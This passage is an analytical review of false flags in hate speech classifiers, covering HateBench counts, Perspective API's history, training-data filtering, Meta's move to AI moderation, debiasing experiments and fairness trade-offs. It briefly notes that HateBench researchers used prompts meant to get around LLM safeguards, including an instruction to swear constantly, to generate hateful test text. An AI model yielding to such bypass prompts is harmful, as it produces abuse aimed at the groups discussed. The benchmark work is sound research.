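The team labeled the plot summaries by age rating, so in one version any summary of a film rated PG-13 or lower counted as harmless. A service that flagged a murder mystery for violence might have been marked wrong for following its own policy. These flags matter to someone who wants an AI system's help writing a murder mystery, but they are not evidence about hate speech detection.

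Perspective's ratio of 1.58 for LGBT people is closer to the original complaint, but it depends heavily on sentences that no user posted. Jigsaw's artificial template sentences made up 55% of the LGBT texts in that part of the test.

The choice of service also affects who is wrongly flagged most often. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) found in *Model-Dependent Moderation* that LLM-based systems can disagree about the same text. One site may therefore remove a post that another accepts, even if both intend to ban the same kind of speech.

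### The HateBench results for "gay"

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on text written by LLMs. They asked six LLMs for statements about each of 34 groups, using three prompts for negative statements and three for positive or neutral ones. Some prompts included instructions designed to get around the models' safeguards. After refusals were discarded, 7,838 texts remained. Two researchers labelled each text and a third settled disagreements, and 3,641 texts were labelled hateful.

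In September 2026, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* reported a new run of the detectors on these texts. It also described a second collection, generated with nine LLMs and labelled by another, GPT-5-mini. Most results resembled the original ones, but nearly every detector did badly on texts about gay people. Perspective reportedly flagged 87 hateful texts and 508 harmless ones. That would put its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, at about 15%.

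These counts can't be correct as published. The number of texts about gay people in each collection, and the share that were hateful, give the following totals:

| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 84 | 138 | 222 |
| New collection | 139 | 175 | 314 |
| Both collections | 223 | 313 | 536 |
| Reportedly flagged by Perspective | 87 | 508 | 595 |

The two collections together contain only 313 harmless texts about gay people, so Perspective can't have wrongly flagged 508 of them, as the paper reports. The team generated only 486 new texts about each group, even counting refusals, which is also fewer than 508. The paper presents the comparison between groups as a result for the original collection, but that collection has only 84 hateful texts about gay people, and Perspective supposedly caught 87.

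Wrong labels don't explain the discrepancy either. When GPT-5-mini labelled the original collection, which people had also labelled, it called 748 harmless texts hateful and only 270 hateful texts harmless. If it made the same kind of mistake on the new collection, some of Perspective's false flags would have been counted as correct, making the reported number of false flags too low.

The team suspects that its thresholds caused the problem. It chose the threshold that gave each detector the highest F1 score, whereas Shen and colleagues had used other values, and the problem disappeared when the team used the original study's results. But the published accuracy figures imply that Perspective made about 920 false flags across all groups in the original study and about 950 in the repeat. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so it can't have added hundreds for one group while raising the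 total by about 30. And no change to the threshold or the model could produce 508 false flags from 138 harmless texts.

A counting error is more likely. The total may include texts about other groups, such as lesbians and bisexual people, that also contain the word "gay". It may also include human-written comments from a third collection that the team tested. The paper doesn't give enough information to decide, so the 508 false flags, mentioned earlier as a sign that the old mistake persists, should not be used to calculate an error rate. The sentence beginning "Gay people are awesome" is still an example of the mistake.

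The original study did contain a weaker version of the pattern, although the repeat study says it did not. Perspective's macro F1 score was 0.667 for texts about gay people, the lowest for any group, compared with 0.675 for lesbians, 0.834 for straight people and 0.933 for Christians. Shen and colleagues reported these scores by group but did not separate false flags from missed attacks, so readers couldn't tell how many harmless texts Perspective had flagged.

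The score allows a rough estimate of the false positive rate for texts about gay people. Perspective caught 87% of hateful texts overall. If it caught the same share of those about gay people, a score of 0.667 would mean that it wrongly flagged about 63 of the 138 harmless ones, or 46%, compared with 22% for all groups. If it caught only half of the hateful texts about gay people, the same score would mean a false positive rate of about 17%. The evidence is therefore compatible with a large bias but doesn't establish one.

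Shen and colleagues also replaced individual words with a placeholder to measure how much each affected a detector's output. In a sample of 1,000 texts, "gay" was the most influential word for Perspective, for OpenAI's moderation service and for TweetHate, a detector trained on tweets. This is consistent with the idea that the word alone can cause false flags, but a detector also needs the identity term to recognise the target of a real attack. On human-written comments, Perspective did better for gay people (0.804) than for straight people (0.757).

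Swearing was another source of false flags. Perspective wrongly flagged about 19% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but 54% of GPT-4's, just over half of which contained profanity. OpenAI's service flagged one of these profane texts, an enthusiastic compliment about women's ability to multitask, as hate. The prompts used to get around the models' safeguards included an instruction to swear constantly, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary writing. But they show that a test's overall false positive rate can depend on how the texts were produced as well as on which groups they mention.

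### Ten years of dependence on Perspective

Perspective features in so many audits because it was free, fast and easy to use. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, when platforms faced growing pressure to deal with online abuse. By 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times*. Jigsaw also published datasets, described its own model's failures and ran a public competition to reduce them. Hartmann and colleagues note that this openness made Perspective's faults unusually well documented, and that the number of criticisms doesn't prove it was worse than services nobody could inspect.

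Researchers used it for several purposes. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues found, 18 were critiques of the tool. They sorted the rest as follows:

| Main use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing it with other detectors | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring abuse in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering text used to train language models | 29 |

Most of these papers used Perspective to measure toxicity rather than studying the tool itself. Any systematic error in its scores could therefore be mistaken for a fact about people or language models. For instance, if Perspective overrated the toxicity of posts by gay users, a study could conclude that gay users were ruder than others.

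Perspective's scores also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained the model without giving researchers version numbers or a complete record of the changes. Retraining was reasonable because slurs and coded expressions change, but researchers couldn't keep using the old version for comparison. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%.

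The update also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark. A company that compared its new model's score with an older published score could have reported progress that came entirely from the update to Perspective. Audits of bias have the same problem. If false flags on "gay" fell between 2018 and 2022, a researcher would need both versions of the model, or scores for the same texts from both dates, to tell whether the model had improved or the test had become easier.

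Other properties of Perspective were hard to discover. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met only one of these conditions. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation didn't mention. In the audit by Anigboro and colleagues, the film summaries averaged 612 words. If the limit applied there, Perspective scored only about the first 85 words of each summary, which may be one reason its ratios for those texts were low.

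Performance also varied between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite the example of an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Perspective supported 18 languages, and a single overall accuracy figure could hide differences this large.

Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. The stated reasons are advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. The service stopped handling requests for new access after February and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. To preserve some evidence, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can still use these scores to compare thresholds or recheck a published result, but they would need the model itself to test how swapping "gay" for "straight" changes the score of a new sentence. Hartmann and colleagues have asked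 Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines.

Some of the obvious replacements have the same weaknesses. Detoxify, a popular free classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public competition data, and its developers warn in the documentation of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the name of its latest model can later refer to a different version. The team that repeated the HateBench study faced a similar problem, because OpenAI had retired the model originally used to test disguised hate speech and the team had to use its successor. Researchers can avoid this problem if they download and keep a copy of the model they use and record the exact instructions they give it.

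### Filtered training text

Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to filter the text they train language models on, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The earlier example of a site with 10,000 posts shows how such a filter could change the training text. The classifier flags 410 of the 1,000 posts containing "Muslim" and 248 of the 9,000 containing "Canadian". If a company drops all the flagged posts, those containing "Muslim" fall from 10% of the total to about 6%. The share of "Muslim" posts that are hateful falls from 30% to 5%, but the company also loses 140 harmless posts about Muslims, which may include the least typical ones, such as quoted abuse or jokes between friends.

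Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, a large collection of web pages that Google prepared for training language models. Google had removed every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, however harmless the rest of the page was. Dodge and colleagues found that this removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups. An article about gay relationships or sexual health could be removed along with pornography.

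The filter's effect on the finished model is harder to measure, because few organisations can afford to train the same large model twice, with and without the filter. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, instead took an existing language model, applied several methods of making its output less toxic, and measured how well it then predicted different kinds of text. Its predictions worsened more for African American English and for text that mentioned minority groups than for other text. The researchers traced this to toxicity datasets that link harmless identity terms and dialect to abuse.

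That experiment shows that reducing toxicity with biased labels can make a model worse at handling ordinary language. It is only indirect evidence about filtering at Google or DeepMind, because it didn't test a filter on the model's original training data. The models were also much smaller and older than current ones, which learn from far more text and may be less affected.

Using the same classifier to filter a model's training data and to evaluate the model can hide harm caused by the filtering. Suppose a company filters its training data with Perspective, which removes harmless writing by gay people, and then uses Perspective to score the finished model's output. The model may rarely mention gay people, and Perspective would tend to give it lower toxicity scores as a result. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and argue that a tool used to grade a model should be independent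 of the one used to build it. Human readers or a different classifier could detect the problem, though a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data might share the same bias.

### Meta's move to AI moderation

Platforms are now giving LLMs decisions that people used to make. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems for moderation. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an Axios report that AI did half of the company's content review by June. *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (MediaPost, 2026) says that Meta planned to send more of its human review requests to LLMs by the end of the year.

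In November, the *Guardian* published accounts by Meta employees who were unhappy with the results of the company's AI content moderation. According to the summary in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), the systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Users also find it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

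These employees can see parts of the system that outside auditors can't, including disbanded teams and failed appeals. But they may mostly see cases that went wrong, and their accounts don't give an error rate. The published summaries also don't mention whether posts that name minority groups are wrongly removed more often than others.

Meta disputes the criticism. It told the *Guardian* that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more actual violations. If so, the change has reduced both kinds of error on average. But Meta didn't give the error rates, so the improvement could be from 10% to 8.7% or from 1% to 0.87%. It also didn't separate wrongly removed posts from other mistakes or give results for particular groups and languages.

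An overall improvement could still leave one group worse off. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 10 of them on posts that mention gay people, and an AI system reviewing the same posts makes 87 mistakes, 20 of them on posts that mention gay people. The system makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many on those posts. Meta's statement doesn't show that this has happened, but its figures don't rule it out.

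Public tests don't settle the question either. The four LLMs that Wang and Song tested rarely flagged simple harmless sentences, but Meta may use different models, instructions and thresholds, and its users write posts that are harder to interpret. To compare the old and new systems, Meta could ask trained reviewers to apply its policy to a random sample of posts, including posts that neither system removed. If Meta then published the false positive and false negative rates for each language and group, outsiders could check for differences that an average wouldn't show.

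In 2026, CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, submitted a public comment titled *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. CyberWell argues that LLM moderation still requires interpreting context. It is also concerned about hate that stays up, and points to inconsistent enforcement against large accounts that repeatedly spread it.

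## Experiments in reducing false flags

Developers can try to reduce a classifier's false flags by adding training examples, hiding words from the model, changing what it learns to avoid or, if it is an LLM, rewriting its instructions. Most experiments with these methods report fewer false flags. Not as many report how many more attacks the classifier then missed, though readers can sometimes estimate this from the published figures.

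### Adding harmless examples

Most of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, so Dixon and colleagues added harmless text that contained the word. They did the same for the other worst-affected identity terms, adding enough text to bring the toxic share of comments containing each term down to the average for the whole collection. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tended to be short and the model was sensitive to length. Based on the frequencies given earlier, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200 new examples.

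Collecting and labelling that many harmless comments would have been expensive. Dixon and colleagues instead used passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. They labelled 1,000 of them as a check and found that 99.5% were harmless. They added 4,620 passages, equal to less than 4% of the original training set. Since extra data of any kind might help, they also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages.

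| | Original model | Random passages added | Balancing passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of differences in false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Sum of differences in false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The balancing passages reduced the differences in false positive rates between terms by 29%, while the random passages slightly increased them. The improvement therefore came from the identity terms in the new text, not its quantity. Overall accuracy barely fell, but most of the original differences remained. The summed differences also don't show whether the model missed more attacks overall.

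Encyclopedia articles contain few sentences like "I am gay", so the model must have learned something about the word "gay" that carried over to a different style of writing. The difference in style may also be one reason so much of the bias remained.

Developers can also make new training examples from old ones. Counterfactual augmentation, one of three methods that Garg and colleagues tested, copies a training comment, swaps in another identity term and keeps the label. For example, a harmless comment about Canadians can be copied as a harmless comment about gay people. Developers don't have to collect new text, but the copied label is wrong whenever the swap changes the meaning, as it does with "That's so gay". The results also depend on the list of terms. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (2022), swapping an identity term changed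 toxicity scores by an average of 0.0086 after training with one set of identity pairs, and by 0.0045 after training with an enlarged set.

### Masking identity terms

Masking replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so "I am gay" and "I am Canadian" both become "I am [identity]". If the system also masks the posts it later classifies, swapping one listed term for another can't change the score. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* confirmed this, with average changes of 0.0001 or less, but concluded that masking discards too much information.

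Masking identity terms removes some information that is needed to recognise hate speech. "The Swiss run the banks here" may be a remark about Zurich, while the same sentence about Jews repeats an antisemitic conspiracy theory. With the group's name masked, a classifier has to give both the same score. Deleting the name altogether is worse, because it can leave a sentence such as "I hate all" without a target. Masking can also fail to hide the group. In Garg and colleagues' example, "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", the last word still reveals the religion.

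Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019), in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, replaced each term with something more general instead of a single placeholder. One version used the term's part of speech, such as "noun", and another used a broader word from a dictionary database. The most successful version used the average of the numerical representations of the term and the words closest to it in meaning.

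This averaging reduced the differences in AUC between terms on the template sentences by 77%, compared with 39% for a repeat of Dixon and colleagues' method. AUC for the whole test rose from 0.948 to 0.971. Another form of generalisation, replacing a term with a random word of similar meaning, increased the differences and lowered AUC to 0.910.

The template test can't measure the main drawback of masking, which is that the classifier loses the information in the group's name. Every identity term appears in the same templates with the same labels, so the name never helps a classifier find the right answer. Real comments are a better test, and on ordinary Wikipedia comments AUC fell only from 0.957 to 0.955 with masking. But few of those comments contain an identity term, so masking could make the classifier considerably less accurate on those that do without changing the overall AUC much.

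Badjatiya and colleagues didn't report false positive or false negative rates. They used their own measure of bias, which is how far the classifier's score for a single word exceeds 0.5. Before any correction, the average excess for the 50 identity terms was 0.0144, which they took as a sign that the classifier was not biased towards these terms. But the average would be the same if 48 terms had no excess and two scored 0.86. A later experiment on the same Wikipedia comments found severe bias against just two identity terms.

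### Words that stand in for the group

Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, trained BERT on the Wikipedia comments and found that it flagged practically every harmless template sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual". Masking the identity terms in the training comments didn't lower the average false positive rate across all 50 terms, which was 7.3% before masking and 7.7% after it.

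Panda and colleagues attribute this failure to BERT's earlier training on large amounts of general text, in which it had learned which words occur together. The Wikipedia comments still contained words such as "homophobia" and "sexuality", and BERT could connect these with "gay" even if it never saw "gay" in a toxic comment. To find such stand-ins, or proxies, they calculated how strongly each word was associated with each identity term:

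$$\text{nPMI}(w, a) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(w,a)}{p(w)\,p(a)}}{-\log p(w,a)}$$

Here p(w) and p(a) are the shares of texts containing the word w and the identity term a, and p(w,a) is the share containing both. The result is 1 if the two always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never occur together. Their most effective method, D-Bias, masks the identity terms and every word whose association with any of them exceeds a threshold.

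| | Ordinary BERT | Identity terms masked | Proxies masked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences: false positive rate | 7.3% | 7.7% | 1.8% |
| Template sentences: false negative rate (calculated) | 9.2% | 9.1% | 11.6% |
| Real comments naming a group: false positive rate | 3.6% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Real comments naming a group: accuracy | 90.7% | 90.7% | 89.8% |

Panda and colleagues didn't report false negatives, but half the template sentences are toxic, so accuracy and the false positive rate together determine the false negative rate, which rose by more than two percentage points. On real comments, accuracy fell even though the model made fewer false flags, which almost certainly means it missed more toxic comments. The words associated with "gay" included "sucks", "die" and several insults, so masking them removed evidence of real attacks.

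For "gay", the paper gives two false positive rates after D-Bias, 38% in the text and 18% in a caption. Only 18% fits the reported accuracy of 83%, since half the sentences are harmless and wrongly flagging 38% of them would limit accuracy to 81%. At the 18% rate, the corrected model missed about 16% of the toxic sentences with "gay". Ordinary BERT had missed practically none of these because it flagged practically every sentence with the word, including the harmless ones.

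Masking random words had no such benefit, so the choice of words mattered.

### Penalising reliance on identity terms

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, left the words in place and trained the model to give them less weight. They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} [\phi(w)]^2$$

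L′ is the ordinary error on the labels, α sets the strength of the penalty, x is the post and S is a list of 25 group names. The importance of a word, φ(w), is the amount by which it raises the score for hate. It is estimated by hiding the word, measuring how far the score changes, and averaging the result over different neighbouring words. Because the average covers many contexts, the penalty makes the model less likely to treat "Muslim" as hateful everywhere, but the model can still learn that "Muslim" is hateful in combination with certain other words.

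In one experiment, researchers trained BERT on posts from Gab and tested it on 12,500 *New York Times* texts, with an equal number for each group name. They assumed that none of the texts were hateful, apart from quotations, so they counted every flag as false. Ordinary BERT flagged a text saying that for many Africans the most threatening ethnic hatred was "black against black".

| Method | Hateful Gab posts missed | Harmless Gab posts flagged (calculated) | News texts flagged |
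|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 33% | 9% | 22% |
| Group names removed | 40% | 9% | 10% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 31% | 9% | 17% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 31% | 12% | 10% |

Removing the group names more than halved the false flags on news, but the model then missed 40% of the hateful posts. The strong penalty reduced false flags on news just as much without missing as many hateful posts. However, it flagged more harmless posts on Gab itself, according to a calculation from the published precision and recall, so it might not help a site whose users write like Gab's. The weak penalty did no worse on Gab but improved less on news.

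Removing identity terms worked for Kennedy and colleagues, although masking them had failed for Panda and colleagues, probably because the tests differed. Kennedy and colleagues removed the terms from both the training and the test texts. Panda and colleagues seem to have left them in the test sentences, since their masked model still treated the terms very differently.

Other researchers only partly reproduced the benefit of the penalty. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, found that the weak penalty reduced missed hate on Gab from 42% to 34% and false flags on news from 30% to 25%. Removing the names reduced the false flags further, to 16%. Kennedy and colleagues had reported that, in a test with posts from Stormfront, the strong penalty cut false flags on news from 7.7% to 4.6%. When Purohit and colleagues repeated that test, false flags rose from 8.1% to 9.1%,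 a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. Calculating the importance of words also slows training. In the original experiment, one pass through the data took 19 minutes instead of 5.

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested more widely the idea of penalising models for relying on identity terms, using several ways of calculating a word's importance. The penalty consistently reduced differences between groups in the rate of missed toxic comments. Differences in false positive rates for race and gender could not fall much, because they were already close to zero in ordinary BERT on the main dataset.

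The same calculations can show which individual decisions should be reviewed. Wang and colleagues ranked 4,000 decisions by Qwen3-4B, a small open LLM, according to how much they depended on words for race. In the top half, swapping the race changed the model's probability by 5.02 percentage points on average, compared with 0.09 in the bottom half. When they asked Qwen3-4B which decisions relied on bias, it picked out only 86, and those were less affected by a swap than the rest. But the importance of identity terms poorly predicted which of several models was fairest. Swapping the terms in some test comments was more reliable and took less computation.

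### Making both versions score alike

Garg and colleagues also trained a model on the result of the swap test itself. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty whenever two versions of a comment get different scores:

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,|g(x) - g(x')|$$

J is the ordinary error for comment x with label y, and x′ is a copy of x with a different identity term. The function g gives the model's raw score, before conversion to the 0-to-1 scale of f. A larger λ penalizes the model more for giving the two versions different scores. Unlike masking, the method leaves the term visible, so the model can still use it where the evidence outweighs the penalty.

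The researchers trained the model with 35 identity terms and kept 12 others for testing, to see whether it had learned to treat identity terms alike in general or only the ones used in training. In one variant, they applied the penalty only to harmless comments, where they expected fewer asymmetric pairs.

Garg and colleagues report that both masking and logit pairing reduced the differences without significantly harming accuracy. The effect on comments about particular groups varied. Some versions passed more harmless comments, and others caught more toxic ones. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* also judged logit pairing the best of the three approaches.

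Making a model's scores more consistent can also widen gaps in its error rates. Wang and colleagues trained BERT with copies of comments in which identity terms had been swapped. For race, the average change in the model's probability after a swap fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But on unaltered comments, the differences between racial groups rose from 0.50 to 5.88 points for false positive rates and from 10.04 to 18.45 points for false negative rates. Real comments about Black and white people differ in more than one word, so equal treatment of swapped sentences doesn't guarantee equal error rates. None of the six methods Wang and colleagues tried on BERT reduced every kind of bias for race, gender and religion.

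### Why automatic corrections fail

The methods above need a list of identity terms. Other methods are designed to find and remove shortcuts automatically. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested several of these on Founta and colleagues' tweet dataset.

One approach trains two models together. The simple model receives only the number of suspect words in a tweet, while the full model receives the whole tweet. Since the simple model already accounts for whatever the suspect words can predict, the full model gains less from relying on them. After training, the researchers discard the simple model. Another approach keeps a third of the training tweets, chosen by how easily a model learns them, on the theory that the easiest ones can be classified with shortcuts.

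| Training method | Harmless tweets with an identity term flagged | F1 on tweets with an identity term |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets, no correction | 10.2% | 89.8 |
| Simple model for swearing | 14.0% | 87.0 |
| Simple model for all suspect words | 11.2% | 85.5 |
| Random third of the tweets | 9.3% | 89.5 |
| Hardest third | 6.3% | 89.5 |
| Easiest third | 5.9% | 86.8 |

The paired models flagged more harmless mentions of minority groups than the uncorrected model did. Zhou and colleagues couldn't apply this method to identity terms alone, because these terms appeared in only about 4% of the training tweets and a model that counted them was right just 63% of the time.

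Training on the hardest third cut the false positive rate by more than a third, but that amounts to two dozen tweets at most. F1 was slightly below the original figure despite fewer false flags, so the model must also have missed slightly more toxic tweets. Training on the easiest third gave the lowest false positive rate, even though identity terms were more strongly tied to toxicity there than in the full data. This contradicts the theory behind the method, and the lower F1 shows that the model also missed more toxic tweets.

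Zhou and colleagues suspected that the labels were at fault, so they tried to correct some of them. They used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If annotators had labeled a tweet toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version non-toxic, the researchers changed the label. They changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on tweets in African American English. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

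The model trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in African American English, down from 16.8%. The best automatic method lowered the rate to 13.7%. Overall F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but the test labels came from the same annotation process as the original training labels, so some predictions counted as new errors may have been correct. In a separate collection of tweets, the share flagged fell from 12.6% to 10.6% for Black authors and from 7.2% to 6.9% for white authors.

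Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting labels works better than debiasing a model trained on bad labels. They tested this only for dialect, and their procedure doesn't transfer to identity terms, because replacing a minority group with a majority one changes what the sentence means. They also warn against using GPT-3's translations in practice, since GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English, and recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect instead.

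### Instructions and written exceptions

The simplest way to try to correct an LLM without retraining it is to tell it to be fair. When Wang and colleagues added such an instruction to Qwen3-4B's prompt, the sum of differences in false positive rates between comments about Christians, Muslims and Jews fell from 21.1 to 4.7 percentage points. Accuracy on those comments rose from 77.5% to 80.5%, and differences in false negative rates (the share of toxic comments missed) hardly changed. The benefits were less consistent elsewhere. For gender, the instruction reduced differences in false positive rates but increased differences in false negative rates from 3.7 to 5.2 points.

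Badhe and Tiwari instead used one LLM to write detailed rules for another. In their main test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon received the errors that the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had made on 480 labelled posts, and wrote ten rules to accompany the official policy. The rules list exceptions before violations, and each one states when it doesn't apply. The smaller model has to cite the rules it uses, so their system, LEDGER, can count how many errors each rule corrects and how many it introduces. LEDGER then keeps, revises or deletes the rule accordingly.

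The table shows how often Flash-Lite labelled non-hateful HateXplain posts about a group as hate speech. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the rules for the last column.

| Group (number of posts) | Policy only | With Gemini's rules | With Claude's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people (29) | 31% | 0% | 21% |
| Women (29) | 14% | 0% | 7% |
| Muslims (19) | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| African people (23) | 61% | 35% | 61% |
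| Jews (11) | 82% | 64% | 64% |
| All eight groups tested (137) | 41% | 17% | 26% |

Gemini's rules also worked with models that had not helped write them. With GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the overall rate fell from 55% to 26%.

These figures are weaker evidence about sentences like "I am a gay man" than they seem, because a post counts as non-hateful here even if it is offensive. On the training posts, all 23 corrections of this kind came from rules that moved a post from "hate speech" to "offensive". Many of the posts were therefore probably rude, and a site that bans rude posts would still remove them. There is also some evidence of a benefit for harmless posts. With GLM-5.2 and a second model that had not been used to write the rules, the share of harmless posts about these groups that received any flag fell by 10 to 15 percentage points.

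Badhe and Tiwari do not report a false negative rate. F1 for hate speech rose from 72.0 to 77.4, but 33 fewer false flags alone should have raised it slightly more. If false flags on all other posts stayed the same, the model missed two to six more of the roughly 155 hateful posts than before.

On a second dataset, taken from Social Bias Frames, false flags increased. Given only the policy, the model had mostly erred by missing implied hate, so LEDGER wrote more rules about violations. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, but the share of non-hateful posts about the tracked groups that were labelled hate speech also rose, from 7% to 19% (two to five of 27 posts). The sample is too small to measure the effect well, but one would expect this trade-off.

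The rules add only about 550 to 700 tokens (words or parts of words) to each request. The labelled examples are a greater burden, especially since the system also needs information on which group each post mentions.

### Equal precision or equal error rates

Developers can't always make every measure equal across groups, however they adjust a classifier. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed this for software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk by a tool called COMPAS. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both were right because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for the Black defendants in the data and 39% for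 the white ones.

The same arithmetic applies to posts. Suppose that a share p of the posts about a group are hateful, and write PPV for precision, FNR for the false negative rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The classifier correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of all the posts. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the wrong flags as a share of all posts, and dividing by the share of harmless posts, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

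$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

Take a classifier with a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% for two groups. If half the posts about one group are hateful, its false positive rate must be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. If 10% of the posts about the other are hateful, the rate must be 0.111 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 2.2%. A developer can fix any two of the three measures at the same level for both groups, but the third will then differ:

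| What is equal for both groups | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Precision 80%, false negative rate 20% | False positive rate 20% | False positive rate 2.2% |
| False positive rate 20%, false negative rate 20% | Precision 80% | Precision 31% |
| Precision 80%, false positive rate 2.2% | False negative rate 91% | False negative rate 20% |

The last row is an example of a bad compromise. Flags are equally reliable for both groups, and harmless posts about either group are equally likely to be flagged, but the classifier misses nine out of ten attacks on the group that is attacked more often.

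Both false positive rates can be low despite this conflict. With a precision of 98% and a false negative rate of 5%, they would be 1.9% and 0.2%. They would still be unequal, but few people would lose a harmless post. The conflict disappears if the base rates are the same or the classifier makes no mistakes. The base rates come from human labels, so if annotators wrongly mark harmless posts about a group as hateful, that group's base rate looks higher than it is.

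### Which error to equalise

Northpointe's position, applied to moderation, favours equal precision, meaning that a flag is equally likely to be correct whichever group a post mentions. This helps moderators decide how much to rely on a flag. But it does little to prevent false flags for someone writing harmlessly about a frequently attacked group, as in the invented example of "Muslim" and "Canadian" posts near the start.

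ProPublica's analysis supports comparing error rates between groups. Chouldechova considers the case where a high-risk rating brings a heavier penalty, and shows that among people who don't reoffend, the gap between two groups' average penalties equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. Similarly, if a site deletes every flagged post, the gap in false positive rates equals the gap in the share of each group's harmless posts that are deleted.

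People under attack have more reason to care about the false negative rate. A site could bring the false positive rate for posts with "Muslim" closer to the rate for other posts by requiring a higher score before it flags them, but it would then miss more attacks on Muslims. Dixon and colleagues treat equality of both error rates as the ideal, so they report a sum of differences for each. Badhe and Tiwari's system searches for the rules with the best F1 scores rather than for equal error rates, and penalises rules that raise the false positive rate for protected groups by more than 10 percentage points.

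Chouldechova argues that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so a formula cannot settle whether to equalize false positive rates or false negative rates. The choice depends partly on what happens after a flag. If the site deletes flagged posts automatically, the case for equal false positive rates is strong. If moderators review each flagged post before the site acts on it, equal false negative rates matter more, because a false positive may only delay the post, while a missed attack never reaches a moderator.

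Whichever rate a site equalises, it also has to keep that rate low. In the invented example, the site could equalise false positive rates by flagging 20% of harmless "Canadian" posts as well. It would then wrongly flag 1,760 of them instead of 88, without helping people who write about Muslims.
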